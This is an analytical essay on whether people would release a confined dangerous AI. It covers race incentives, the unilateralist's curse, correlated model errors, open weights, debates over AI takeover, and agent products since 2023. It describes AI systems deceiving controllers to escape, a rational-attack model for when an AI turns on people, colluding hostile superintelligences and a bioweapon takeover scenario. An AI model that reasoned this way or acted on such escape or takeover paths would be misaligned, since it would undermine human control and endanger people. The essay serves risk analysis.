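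A research team's confidence that its system is harmless is harder to count as a reason. If the team is right, it has released a harmless system, which has no bearing on premise 2. Only teams that are wrong matter to the premise, and they would be just as confident as teams that are right.

People might also release a system because they think confining it is more dangerous. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for giving AI agents legal freedoms. Some of these agents may have goals that conflict with ours, and an agent under tight control has a reason to deceive the people controlling it or to escape. The post argues that it would have less reason to do either if the law let it pursue its goals openly. This argument doesn't fit neatly under any of Sotala's headings, since its reasons are largely strategic and it doesn't assume that the agents are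 harmless. Whether or not the proposal is wise, it makes premise 2 harder to dismiss, because even careful people could disagree about whether caution requires confinement.

### What a box can protect against

Premise 1 holds only for a box around a particular machine. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* uses "containment" in a wider sense that includes "AI enforcement" in the rest of the world, which could protect against a system that nobody has boxed. Review boards could also protect against such a system by preventing people from launching it.

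A box can also help prevent harm from systems outside it. If the chemist finds during testing that her system lies about its results, she can warn the laboratory across town, which may decide not to connect a system of the same design. But the warning protects people only if the other laboratory acts on it. Premise 1 does, however, overstate the protection a box gives in another respect, since a confined adviser can do plenty of harm if its company follows its every recommendation.

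### Would anyone be so foolish?

An obvious objection to premise 2 is that nobody would be foolish enough to release a dangerous AI. A passage in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*, the 2018 collection in which Sotala's chapter appeared, anticipates a version of this objection, that humanity "would never be foolish enough to hand over all the power" to machines. The passage suggests neither that people would hand over power voluntarily nor that machines would deliberately seize it. People could instead give up control gradually, as the managers do when they slowly stop checking their adviser's recommendations, without ever making a single decision to release a dangerous AI.

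The reply also treats humanity as a single decision-maker that weighs all the harms against all the benefits. In practice, particular companies, officials and individuals make the decision, and they may receive most of the benefit and suffer little of the harm.

A better objection is that companies do bear some of the cost when their systems fail. Sotala accepts this and thinks it limits how much control large, established companies will give to AI. But he argues that these costs restrain newcomers much less, because a startup has little to lose and autonomous AI may be its best chance of beating the established firms.

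Suppose that putting an AI system in charge of a business would earn the owner $10 million, with a 1% chance of an accident that does $10 billion of damage to the public. The expected damage is $100 million, so nobody should do it. An established firm worth $5 billion could lose everything, so its own expected loss is $50 million and it declines. A startup worth $20 million could also lose everything, but its expected loss is only $200,000, so it goes ahead. The danger to the public is the same as if the large firm had done it.

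Company law may make the gamble easier still. Sotala cites Bayern's work on how, under US law, someone can register a limited liability company, sign an agreement that the company will do whatever an AI decides, and then withdraw. Founders could give several AI systems a little money each and let them run their own companies, risking only that money. Sotala argues that if some of these companies began to beat established competitors, the competitors would come under pressure to hand control to AI too. Large firms might therefore not stay cautious.

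His evidence that firms will accept such risks is weaker. In 2012 the trading company Knight Capital lost $440 million through a software fault, yet financial firms went on trusting algorithms with enormous sums. Sotala takes this as a sign that some companies would put an AI in charge if the potential profit were large enough. But most firms that use trading software can expect to survive its mistakes, and even a founder who goes bankrupt can start again. A founder who understood that an AI catastrophe could kill everyone, including her, would have a selfish reason to keep the AI confined, however little money she had invested.

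For the worst outcomes, then, premise 2 depends more on confidence than on greed. Most people who released a system that could kill them would believe that it wouldn't. Sotala wrote in 2016 that AI researchers used no confinement safeguards and connected many systems directly to the internet, because they reasonably believed that these systems were nowhere near general intelligence. He hoped that researchers would adopt safeguards as the systems improved. This practice is weak evidence about what people would do with a dangerous system, since researchers connected their programs because those programs were harmless. But if connecting everything is normal, someone has to notice when it becomes dangerous and persuade colleagues to change what they do.

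Armed forces have reasons to reduce human control even when they judge the danger correctly. Sotala summarises three that Sparrow identified. First, remotely piloted drones need a lot of communications capacity, which limits how many can fly at once, and an enemy can jam the signal. An underwater drone would have to operate in silence before and during combat. Second, air combat already strains the human nervous system, so further progress may require removing the pilot from the decisions. Third, routine drone flights are so monotonous that boredom contributes to accidents, and operators are expensive to train and pay. In the first case, the link to a human operator is itself the military weakness, so a government that keeps it could lose to one that doesn't.

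These weapons are narrow systems, and a drone that can fly without a radio link poses little threat to civilisation. The example supports premise 2 only if armies would also gain from giving more general systems the same freedom. Sotala and Yampolskiy think warfare could plausibly use all the intelligence available. In his chapter, Sotala warns that, without enough regulation, states and businesses could compete to remove human control, much as governments now compete to cut taxes.

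Regulation could change the incentives. Sotala wrote, in reply to a reader of his 2018 summary, that some kind of regulation might deal with corporations that used early forms of AGI to run their daily business, though many details would have to be right for it to work. In the invented example, a law could require the startup to insure against the full $10 billion of damage. A fair premium would be about $100 million, so the startup would give up the idea. But the law would have to apply wherever a startup could register, so the problem becomes getting different actors to follow the same rule.

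### Could a cautious leader restrain the others?

Premise 3 is hard to deny as it stands, because the chemist's box does not restrict the other laboratory. But an actor careful enough to confine its own system may have other ways to influence everyone else. Sotala and Yampolskiy report Holden Karnofsky's suggestion that the first team to build a tool-like oracle could use it to become powerful enough to prevent the creation of other AGIs. In that case the box would confine the team's own system, and the team would use its power to restrain everyone else.

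A government is a more familiar candidate for the role. The survey describes Wilson's proposal for an international treaty under which a body of experts would decide when a line of research had become dangerous enough to worry about. States would then have to regulate or temporarily ban it. But even one nation's refusal might lead to catastrophe, and countries have found it very hard to cooperate on nuclear disarmament and climate change. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that rules may be ineffective if developers privately think the danger is overblown and follow only the letter of the rules.

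McKibben's examples in the survey of technologies that people have given up include seafaring in China in the 1400s, firearms in Japan in the 1600s, the pesticide DDT, and CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Sotala and Yampolskiy objected that the first two renunciations did not last, since China now has a navy and Japan fought in the Second World War, and that DDT and CFCs had reasonable substitutes, which AGI probably does not. They found no precedent for permanently giving up a technology with so many uses. They supported regulating AGI, which they thought more promising than banning it because many technologies have come under international rules, but they admitted that the best form of regulation was unclear.

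Much depends on whether anyone can detect a violation. The survey cites writers who thought that AGI would be far easier to develop in secret than nuclear weapons, which need a large infrastructure. It also notes that advanced research tends to require major investments, which even modest surveillance might reveal. Branwen pointed out that faster chips come from a few expensive factories, which he thought would be easy to regulate. Shulman suggested that AI systems could serve as treaty inspectors, with unlimited access to a country's secrets as long as they could report nothing except violations.

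Most of these proposals concern who can build an advanced system, and release is a separate problem. An inspector may be able to count the computers in a large laboratory, but connecting one of them to the internet takes a few minutes and looks like ordinary work. A treaty that restricts construction to three laboratories makes the problem smaller, because three are easier to watch than three hundred, but the people confining the system at each one still have their own reasons to release it.

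A leader's caution might make others less careful. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that if one country limits its AGI research, others may have an incentive to develop AGI faster, because the first to build it could gain an immense economic and military advantage. The same could apply to confinement. If the leading company keeps its best system in a box and sells only slow, carefully checked answers, a rival could compete by offering a system that does the whole job. Similarly, Miller argued that the more developers there are, the more likely each is to take a risk, because each expects that somebody else will otherwise take it first.

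AI systems could also police one another. The survey describes a proposal by Goertzel and Pitt for a community of AGIs of roughly equal intelligence that would stop any member that began to behave dangerously. Such a community might react faster than people could. Sotala and Yampolskiy object that it would protect humanity only if most of its members had goals compatible with ours, and that a sufficiently advanced newcomer might still defeat it. These AGIs would also need to monitor networks and act against other systems, so their makers would have to release them from confinement and rely on them to behave well.

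Each of these objections describes how one actor might prevent another from releasing a dangerous system, and none relies on the first actor's box to do it. They are reasons to doubt that a release is inevitable, but they leave premise 3 intact.

### What the argument leaves open

The argument assumes a perfect box, so it provides no evidence that real boxes fail. Its premises would be equally true whether Vinge's prisoner always got out or never did.

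The argument also doesn't show that a released system would be hostile. Sotala divides the usual case for AI risk into two claims: that an AI could become capable of serious harm, and that it might act on values that conflict with humanity's. His chapter is mostly about the first. Releasing a system gives it more opportunity to do harm, but whether it does so depends on its goals and the consequences it predicts.

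The chapter includes a simple model of that choice, which Sotala takes from Shulman. Let P be the probability that an AI assigns to winning if it turns against people, and let U be how much it values each outcome. A rational AI attacks if

P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation).

If a successful attack is worth 100 to the AI, a failed one 0 and continued cooperation 60, it attacks only when it thinks its chance of winning is above 60%. Release could raise that chance by giving it money, allies or somewhere to hide. Release could also make cooperation more attractive, which is roughly the aim of the proposal in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. If cooperation were worth 90, the AI would need to be more than 90% sure of winning. The model assumes that the AI is rational, and Sotala warns against relying on this. The model also leaves out harm that a released system could do by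 accident.

Confinement still has value if the argument is right, because every actor that keeps a dangerous system in a box removes one possible source of disaster, whatever the others do. Boxes and rules also depend on each other. The startup in the example won't keep its system confined unless a law requires it, but a government can't usefully pass that law until someone has built a box that works.

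## Whether one actor is enough

A release can be likely even when each actor is very unlikely to make one. Suppose that N actors could each release a dangerous AI system, that each has the same probability p of doing so within a certain period, and that no actor's decision affects another's. One actor holds back with probability 1 − p, so all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one releases a system is therefore

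1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 1%, the total probability is about 10% for 10 actors, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. With 100 actors, it stays below 10% only if each actor's probability is about 0.1% or less. More time has the same effect as more actors, so ten laboratories that each run a 1% risk every year also reach a total of 63% after a decade.

Some actors will be less careful than others, and the total probability depends mostly on the less careful ones. If 99 laboratories each have a probability of 0.1% and one has a probability of 30%, the total is about 37%. Reducing the probability to zero at the 99 careful laboratories would only lower the total to 30%.

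Nobody has measured p, and it would surely be lower for a system that everyone recognised as deadly than for one that seemed harmless. We therefore can't use the formula to estimate how likely a release is, but it does show why knowing that almost everyone will be careful isn't very reassuring.

### The unilateralist's curse

People might release a dangerous system even if none of them were greedy or reckless. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a group whose members all want to do good but disagree about whether some step would be good. If any member can act alone, the group will take harmful steps too often, and the problem gets worse as the group grows.

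One example is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. In the mid-1800s many people could have imported them, but there were virtually none until 1859, when a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin brought in a dozen or two. He reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm and would provide some hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. It made no difference how many other landowners had thought rabbits a bad idea or had never considered importing them.

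In the mathematical version, a step has a true value that nobody knows. Each actor's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and they act if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1, so the step is harmful, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An actor will wrongly think the step is good if their error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. With five actors, all five estimates are negative about 42% of the time (0.84^5), so at least one actor takes the step 58% of the time. With twenty actors, the figure is 97%.

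Although each of these actors is as likely to guess too low as too high, the group is biased toward acting because its most optimistic member decides for everyone. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value. A few overly cautious members rarely block a good step, because somebody else will usually take it. The bias does less harm, though still some, when people can undo the step.

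The curse comes from mistaken estimates, but extra releases can be dangerous even when everyone's estimate is right. If each new system has an independent 5% chance of turning out hostile, ten releases carry about a 40% chance of at least one hostile system. Each actor might know this and still think a 5% risk is worth taking.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". Someone who wants to do good and could act alone should become less willing to act, by enough to cancel the group's bias toward acting. The members can start by sharing their evidence, which may settle the disagreement. If it doesn't, each can require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. Under the paper's assumptions, the best threshold for four actors is about 1 instead of 0. When the true value is −1, this reduces the probability that someone takes the harmful action from about 50% to about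 9%.

The members can also defer to the group's decision, even if they privately disagree with it. A majority vote among the five actors in the example would approve the harmful step only 3% of the time. Even an arbitrary rule that only the tallest member may decide would reduce the risk from 58% to 16%.

A vote helps only if everyone respects the result. In one of the paper's examples, five nations could each carry out a project to cool the planet. Four agree to accept a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. A vote among five AI laboratories would also leave out nearly everyone who might suffer from a release.

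Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle would sometimes have had bad results. It seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and that Daniel Ellsberg should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, since most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it wrong. One of their answers is that people in Galileo's time were already too deferential, so the curse partly offset their deference. Whether AI developers today are too deferential or too independent is an open question. But a developer who wrongly holds back a system can usually release it later, while the damage from a wrong release may be impossible to undo.

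### Would rational actors hold back?

The 58% figure assumes that each actor follows their own estimate, but the essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that rational, well-intentioned actors wouldn't. In its example, scientists have accidentally created a dangerous virus and must decide whether to publish. One scientist thinks publication would do good. Her choice matters only if nobody else publishes, but in that case everyone else must have thought it harmful. Her judgment is no better than theirs, so she should probably stay silent.

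If everyone reasoned this way, they would all stay silent whatever they thought. She could then learn nothing about their opinions from their silence, so she might as well trust her own judgement and publish. In the stable outcome, each scientist who favours publication publishes only some of the time.

Suppose 15 scientists each judge correctly 75% of the time whether a paper should be published. The paper is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, and wrongly publishing is as bad as wrongly staying silent. If the scientists all follow their own judgement, a harmful paper is published 99% of the time. If each also accounts for what the others will do, the stable outcome is that those who favour publication publish about 15% of the time, and a harmful paper is published about 43% of the time. Adding more scientists hardly changes the 43% figure, but pushes the 99% figure towards 100%.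 A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Careful individual reasoning therefore reduces the risk substantially, but deciding together reduces it far more.

This reply assumes that the actors care only about the common good, and it applies less well to firms that also want profit. The scientist can ignore the possibility that somebody else will publish, because her own decision then makes no difference. But if a rival releases a system similar to a firm's, the public faces the danger anyway and the firm only loses sales by holding back, so it has a reason to release its own.

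The essay cites a study of US federal auctions in which firms seemed to allow for the winner's curse impressively well. This is good evidence that firms can reason this way when their mistakes lose them their own money, but most of the harm from a dangerous AI system could fall on other people.

Fear of a catastrophe can even make an actor hurry. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which an actor believes its own system would be safer than its rival's. The worse the actor thinks a disaster would be, the more it wants to deploy first, and the less it needs to gain from doing so. If two laboratories each believe their own system is safer, both may rush for the sake of safety, although at most one of them can be right.

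Self-interest can also favour restraint. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a leading country may choose to pause even though it would probably win, because it considers a catastrophe worse than losing to its rival. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives an example in which winning a race is worth at most 1.5 times as much as cooperating, and racing carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe. If defeat and catastrophe are both worth nothing, a country gains by breaking an agreement only when its chance of winning is above 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or 74%. Two evenly matched countries would therefore keep the agreement.

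These results depend on each country suffering much of the harm from a catastrophe and judging the risk correctly. A country that put the risk at 1% would break the agreement once its chance of winning reached 67%, and one that valued victory three times as much as cooperation would do so at 37%, even if it agreed that the risk was 10%. Two governments might both meet these conditions, but hundreds of companies are less likely to all do so, and the argument holds if even one does not.

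### Actors who influence each other

The formula assumes that actors decide independently, but in practice they copy each other, obey the same laws and use the same few AI models. If each of 100 actors has a 1% probability of releasing a system, the formula gives a 63% probability that at least one does so. The true probability could be as low as 1%, if they all always make the same decision, or as high as 100%, if exactly one of them is certain to release a system to fill a gap in the market and each is equally likely to be the one.

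Shared laws are more likely to move the total towards the lower end. Suppose a law has a 90% chance of stopping everyone, and if it fails, each of the 100 actors has a 10% chance of releasing a system. Each actor's overall probability is still 1%, but the probability of at least one release is only about 10%. If the law fails, though, about ten actors release their systems at once, and the rest of the world has to deal with them all.

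Copying can also raise p itself. If one company removes a safeguard and nothing bad happens, its competitors may remove theirs. They may give this too much weight, since a safeguard against a rare disaster will seem unnecessary most of the time.

Actors may also learn from failures. *Safety Cases* (2024), which discusses how developers could justify deploying an advanced system, considers a deployment of many AI subsystems, any of which might try to cause a catastrophe. It rejects the assumption that their attempts are independent, because developers who saw one fail would watch the others more closely. In the simplest version of this argument, developers prevent all further attempts once they catch one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, the total risk is then at most 1%, because the first attempt either succeeds or leads developers to prevent the rest. With 100 independent attempts,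 the risk would be about 63%.

A developer that discovers a failure can shut down its own subsystems but not those of other companies. Before shutting down their own, those companies would have to hear about the failure and believe that it applied to them. A company that caught its system misbehaving might prefer to keep quiet, and a competitor that did hear about it might decide that its own system was different.

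One AI model might not be very different from another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, although the models may have seen the answers to some questions during training.

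Choosing models for their differences seems to reduce errors a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared how 38 models structured their answers to unrelated prompts, then formed groups of five models that differed from each other as much as possible on this measure. By majority vote, these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than groups of similar ability.

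None of these experiments involved asking a model whether a company should release an AI system, so they are only indirect evidence. But they suggest that asking several models to check safety tests would give laboratories less protection than they expected. If the models all missed the same flaw, several laboratories might release flawed systems at about the same time. If the models all raised the same false alarm, the laboratories could also all hold back systems that were safe to release.

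### Developers and users

N, the number of actors, can refer to two very different groups. A few developers build the strongest AI systems, while an enormous number of users connect AI systems to their email, files and bank accounts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that AI had reached mass adoption faster than the personal computer or the internet. An argument that starts with millions of careless users and ends with the release of a civilisation-ending system combines the number of users with the danger of the systems that only a few developers build.

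If each of a million users has a one-in-a-million chance of doing a particular foolish thing, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will do it. So it is safe to assume that some user will give a system whatever access the product allows. But most of these users' systems are far from able to cause a catastrophe. And if the system runs on the developer's computers, the developer can block a dangerous kind of connection for every customer at once.

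Suppose five leading developers each have a 1% probability of offering a dangerous system that users can freely connect. The probability that at least one does is about 5%. If one does, some user among a million will almost certainly connect it to something important, so the total risk of a dangerous connection is also about 5%. Having more users doesn't make developers more likely to offer such a system. This risk is much lower than the formula gives when N is a million, though 5% is still high for a catastrophe.

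Open weights make this separation harder to maintain, because the developer can't block connections on other people's computers. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) adds that users can remove the model's guardrails. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the strongest open-weight models have been only four months behind the best private ones on average since January 2026. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026, and Semafor reports an estimate of four to seven months from the UK government's AI institute.

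Tests with public questions may make the gap look smaller than it is. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of roughly four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Even eight to ten months gives everyone else little time to prepare for a dangerous capability.

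Falling costs have a similar effect, because a user also needs to be able to run the model. Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the price of using a model of a given ability falls 10- to 1,000-fold each year. Even at the slowest of these rates, a task that costs $10,000 today would cost $10 in three years.

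For any one capability, then, the number of actors able to release it may grow from three or four to thousands within a couple of years. This would change if the leading developers stopped publishing weights, or if the dangerous systems needed far more computing power than most people could buy. Sotala's *AI risk model* (2016) makes a similar point about hardware, and adds that if the first laboratories to build an advanced AI keep it confined, other projects have time to catch up. Confinement by the leaders can therefore increase the number of actors who later have to be cautious.

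### When one release is enough

The calculations so far have treated any release as the outcome to avoid. Under premise 4, one release may also be enough for catastrophe, which is true of some harms but not others. If each released system steals $10 million before somebody stops it, a hundred releases cost $1 billion, and each company that keeps its system confined prevents $10 million of that loss. The damage then depends on the number of releases, and it hardly matters whether there is at least one.

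The number of actors who release an AI system matters much less if a single release could start a pandemic that kills most people, or let an AI system take control of the world. One company's failure could then be catastrophic even if ninety-nine others were careful. Premise 4 is about harms like these.

Many harms fall in between, because other people have a chance to contain them. Let s be the probability that a release leads to catastrophe despite everyone's efforts to stop it. If each release is a separate test of those efforts, the probability of catastrophe is

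1 − (1 − ps)^N.

With 100 actors and p at 1%, the probability of catastrophe is 63% if every release is catastrophic. If the rest of the world can stop nine releases out of ten, s is 10% and the probability falls to about 10%. The actors could achieve the same reduction by lowering p to 0.1%. The reduction from stopping releases would be smaller if all the systems exploited the same weakness, or if several appeared at once.

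Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that humanity could survive a hostile superintelligence because the damage an actor can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. His example is North Korea, which by one estimate has more than 50 nuclear weapons. With that arsenal it might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. Barak thinks that a superintelligence bent on destroying humanity would succeed if it were the only one. If there were many, the outcome would depend on whether more of the world's computing power went to defence than to attack, much as police and armies now have more resources than criminals and terrorists.

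He adds that very large attacks may be disproportionately hard. Killing a thousand people in one attack is harder than killing the same number in many small ones, and killing everyone would be harder still. But an AI system might not need to kill everyone to take control, and an attacker can choose the weakest point while defenders have to protect every point.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes the case in more detail in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, an AI system secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030 and then triggers them. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI extraordinary powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He suggests that better air filtering might reduce the spread of disease by a factor of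 four, immediate warnings to infected people by three, and stronger immune defences by one and a half, for a combined factor of 18. He thinks a reduction of this size would stop even measles from spreading, and that sensors could detect an unfamiliar virus early.

These defences don't have to be perfect. An AI that already had a powerful position would have much to lose from a failed attack, so Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure could deter it. The same risk would not deter a system that expected its owners to shut it down next week, since it would have little to lose. Buterin's argument also requires that the AI does not control every local police force and cannot disable everyone's defences by hacking or persuade people that they don't need any. He concludes that defence is unrealistic precisely when one actor gets very far ahead.

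Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replies that even a six-month lead may be too much. During very rapid progress, a hostile AI six months ahead could think of an attack that the defenders had missed, or sabotage their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of each other, but at least one would need a trustworthy AI, and making its AI trustworthy might set that company back by more than three months. Tom Davidson, commenting on the post, thought that a six-month lead might matter less, because the attacker would need years to build factories, robots and other physical infrastructure. They disagree mainly about whether an AI would need this infrastructure before it could defeat everyone else.

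The defenders' AI systems might also be hostile. Another commenter, Abram Demski, pointed out that even hundreds of companies would train their systems with similar methods and data. The experiments on shared errors give this worry some support, although choosing the same wrong answer in a test is very different from having the same hostile goal. Lukas Finnveden argued that several hostile superintelligences might work together to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson asked why none of them would side with humans instead, since one that informed on the others could be rewarded through the courts and other institutions that people already trust. Finnveden agreed that people should try to offer such deals, but doubted that they would offer enough or could tell which AI was being honest.

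Even well-meaning AI defenders could do a lot of damage. Sotala doubted that playing superintelligent systems against each other would help people much, since people might be harmed in the conflict. He also cited the Flash Crash, a sudden fall in stock prices in 2010, as a case where quite simple trading programs interacted in ways nobody had expected.

Defences also have to exist before the attack. In the same discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky asked why, if defensive AI naturally kept ahead of harmful AI, nobody had already built one that could talk people out of chatbot-induced psychosis. One neglected harm doesn't prove that people would neglect a threat to everyone, but it is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that a defence will be built because it is technically possible.

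If Buterin's argument is right, open weights would help defenders keep up by spreading AI widely, but they would also increase the number of actors who could release a dangerous system. Suppose that five actors have such a system, that each has a 1% probability of releasing it, and that half of all releases would be catastrophic. The total risk of catastrophe is about 2.5%. If 500 equally careful actors had the system, defenders would have to keep 99.5% of releases from becoming catastrophic to hold the risk at that level. Defences might improve that much against fraud or hacking, where people get frequent practice. That is much less plausible for a new kind of biological attack, which defenders may have to stop the first time they see it.

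The balance also depends on who releases the AI. If a small company released a year-old model, that model would face stronger AI systems everywhere, and other people could probably contain the damage unless it involved something like a pandemic. A leading developer's newest system might have no equal, and its owners and government might already trust it. For takeover by an AI, premise 4 is therefore most plausible for the few leading developers and least plausible for the millions of users, who are so numerous that one of them will almost certainly release an AI.

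## What developers and users have done since 2023

Nobody has measured how likely a developer or user is to release a dangerous AI system, but the products that companies have launched since 2023 provide evidence about two simpler predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people connect their systems to the world because it is useful and profitable. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected owners to stop approving each of a system's actions wherever they had to compete on speed.

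On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares treat the matter as settled. Fifteen years ago, they recall, sceptics objected that nobody would be dumb enough to give an AI much freedom of action. Now, they write, AI companies make every effort to connect their systems to the internet, and smaller developers attach each new model to every tool they can. An AI that can read your email and browse the web can earn more money, and Microsoft and Apple were already promoting AI that sees users' email, photos and calendars. They are right that people have made these connections, but they write much less about the limits people set.

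### From web pages to whole computers

On 23 March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT. Without tools, a language model can only produce text, and someone or something else has to act on it. A plugin lets the model look up information or use an outside service. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) lists early plugins from companies including Expedia, Instacart and Slack, along with a web browser and a programming tool that OpenAI built. Users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT's launch, and many outside developers were already experimenting with similar ideas.

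OpenAI's testers had found that, without safeguards, plugins could send fraudulent emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse information. The company therefore allowed the browser to fetch pages but not to submit forms. It ran the model's programs without internet access, and accepted that this made them less useful. It also started with a small number of developers and paying customers, and planned to admit more people as it learned more. Even a request for a page can carry information out, and OpenAI claimed only that restricting the browser reduced the risk. Still, this was far from a full release, and the company could have switched off its own browser if the risks had proved worse than it expected.

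By the end of 2025, companies had relaxed several of these limits. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 prominent agents that were publicly available by then. One is OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites for its user. The programs it runs have limited network access, whereas the 2023 tool had none. It works on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, and the user has to approve sensitive steps such as payments.

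Another was Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, from the company Perplexity. Comet carries out a user's task without stopping for approval. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of the agent and no documented sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. OpenAI's approval step protects people who use ChatGPT Agent but not those who use Comet, which offers a similar service under quite different limits.

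OpenClaw gives an agent wider access than either product. It is an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) dates its release to November 2025. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), an OpenClaw agent needs its user's local files and the login details for any accounts it is to use. It can then run commands and handle email, calendars and web services. It can also install new skills from a marketplace or change its own code, so a user who knows which accounts she has handed over may not know what the agent will later be able to do with them.

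Because people run OpenClaw themselves, its developers can't supervise each copy, but they do choose the default settings. In their security guide, they explain that the agent can by default run commands on the user's machine without asking first. They describe this as a deliberate choice for a personal assistant with one trusted user. They also advise people to start with the least access that works and widen it as they gain confidence, and they warn that no setup is "perfectly secure". The guide includes a stricter configuration that stops the agent from running commands at all.

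The program quickly became popular. By May 2026, more than 360,000 people had starred it on GitHub, a code-sharing site, making it the sixth most-starred project there. People can star a program with one click without installing it, so the number is better evidence of interest than of delegation.

Ma and colleagues collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 31 January to 26 April 2026, and used a language model to select and label first-hand accounts of using OpenClaw. Their main analysis covers 73,093 of these accounts. Each label recorded something the writer cared about, such as cost or control, and whether the agent had supported or undermined it. The agent had supported what writers cared about 68% of the time when they described how well it did its job, and 11% of the time when they described being exposed to a risk.

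People usually write about a risk because something has worried them, so the second figure should not be read as an accident rate. The topics they raised are more informative. Their concerns centered on the conditions they had set for the agent, including what it could access, what it cost and when it had to ask permission. Those who described supervising it were mostly dissatisfied. These users were clearly thinking about limits, but people who gave an agent all their passwords and didn't think about it again would be less likely to post.

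Developers have also given their own systems wide access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, reported that a year earlier the company would have rejected out of hand the idea of giving its model, Claude, enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access was now routine. Anthropic explained that agents could now do work that had once required a person or a team, so not using them was increasingly a disadvantage.

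The developer describes the same incentive that Sotala did, and that incentive changed the company's practice within a year. The change was not necessarily reckless. Anthropic reports that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while wider access and greater capabilities have increased the damage a failure could do. Whether total risk rises depends on which changes faster. If the chance of a failure drops from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 while the possible damage grows from $1 million to $20 million, the expected loss doubles from $10,000 to $20,000.

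### Paying for things

People have been slower to trust AI agents with money. In September 2025 OpenAI began letting users buy products directly in ChatGPT. Users had to approve each step before the system acted, according to Fortune (2025), which said it was easy to imagine a later version that would buy things without checking back. The service, Instant Checkout, worked with only some merchants and had struggled, as Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported the following June.

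By then OpenAI had a partnership with Visa that could support payments by agents, though neither company knew exactly what this would look like for users. Axios gave the example of OpenAI's programming agents, which might eventually buy computing services on their own, within limits the user had set. Writers on AI risk worry about AI systems that pay for their own computing power, and this would be a small, supervised version of that.

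Fortune (2026) reported that Visa expected people to approve most purchases at first, because consumers would take time to trust agents with their shopping. Mastercard was planning to let agents buy services for businesses. For instance, a coffee shop owner could authorise an agent to pay web and advertising companies for a campaign. The owner would approve the project rather than individual payments, and might not know in advance which companies the agent would choose.

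On 13 November 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet with Visa, Mastercard and American Express. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reports that it works with OpenAI's "dots" agents. A user adds a card once. Before an agent buys something, the user sees the items, the total and the card, and approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network then issues substitute card details, called a token, and charges the real card. The agent never sees the real card number, so it can't reveal it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) adds that the service was initially available only to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States.

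According to Newsroom America, OpenAI expects users to eventually delegate purchases entirely, after setting a spending limit, a category of goods or a period of time. Sotala and Yampolskiy predicted this shift away from approval, but it hasn't happened quickly. More than a year after Instant Checkout, and with 1.2 billion people using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI's new wallet still required a person to approve every purchase.

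One likely reason is that mistakes with money are expensive for the companies involved. Customers dispute payments they didn't intend to make, and somebody has to cover the loss. ChatGPT Wallet preserves the card's usual protections in eligible disputes, and OpenAI is working with several fraud-prevention firms. Sotala expected such costs to restrain established companies, and they seem to have done so here. They would restrain an agent less if it paid in a currency with no bank behind it.

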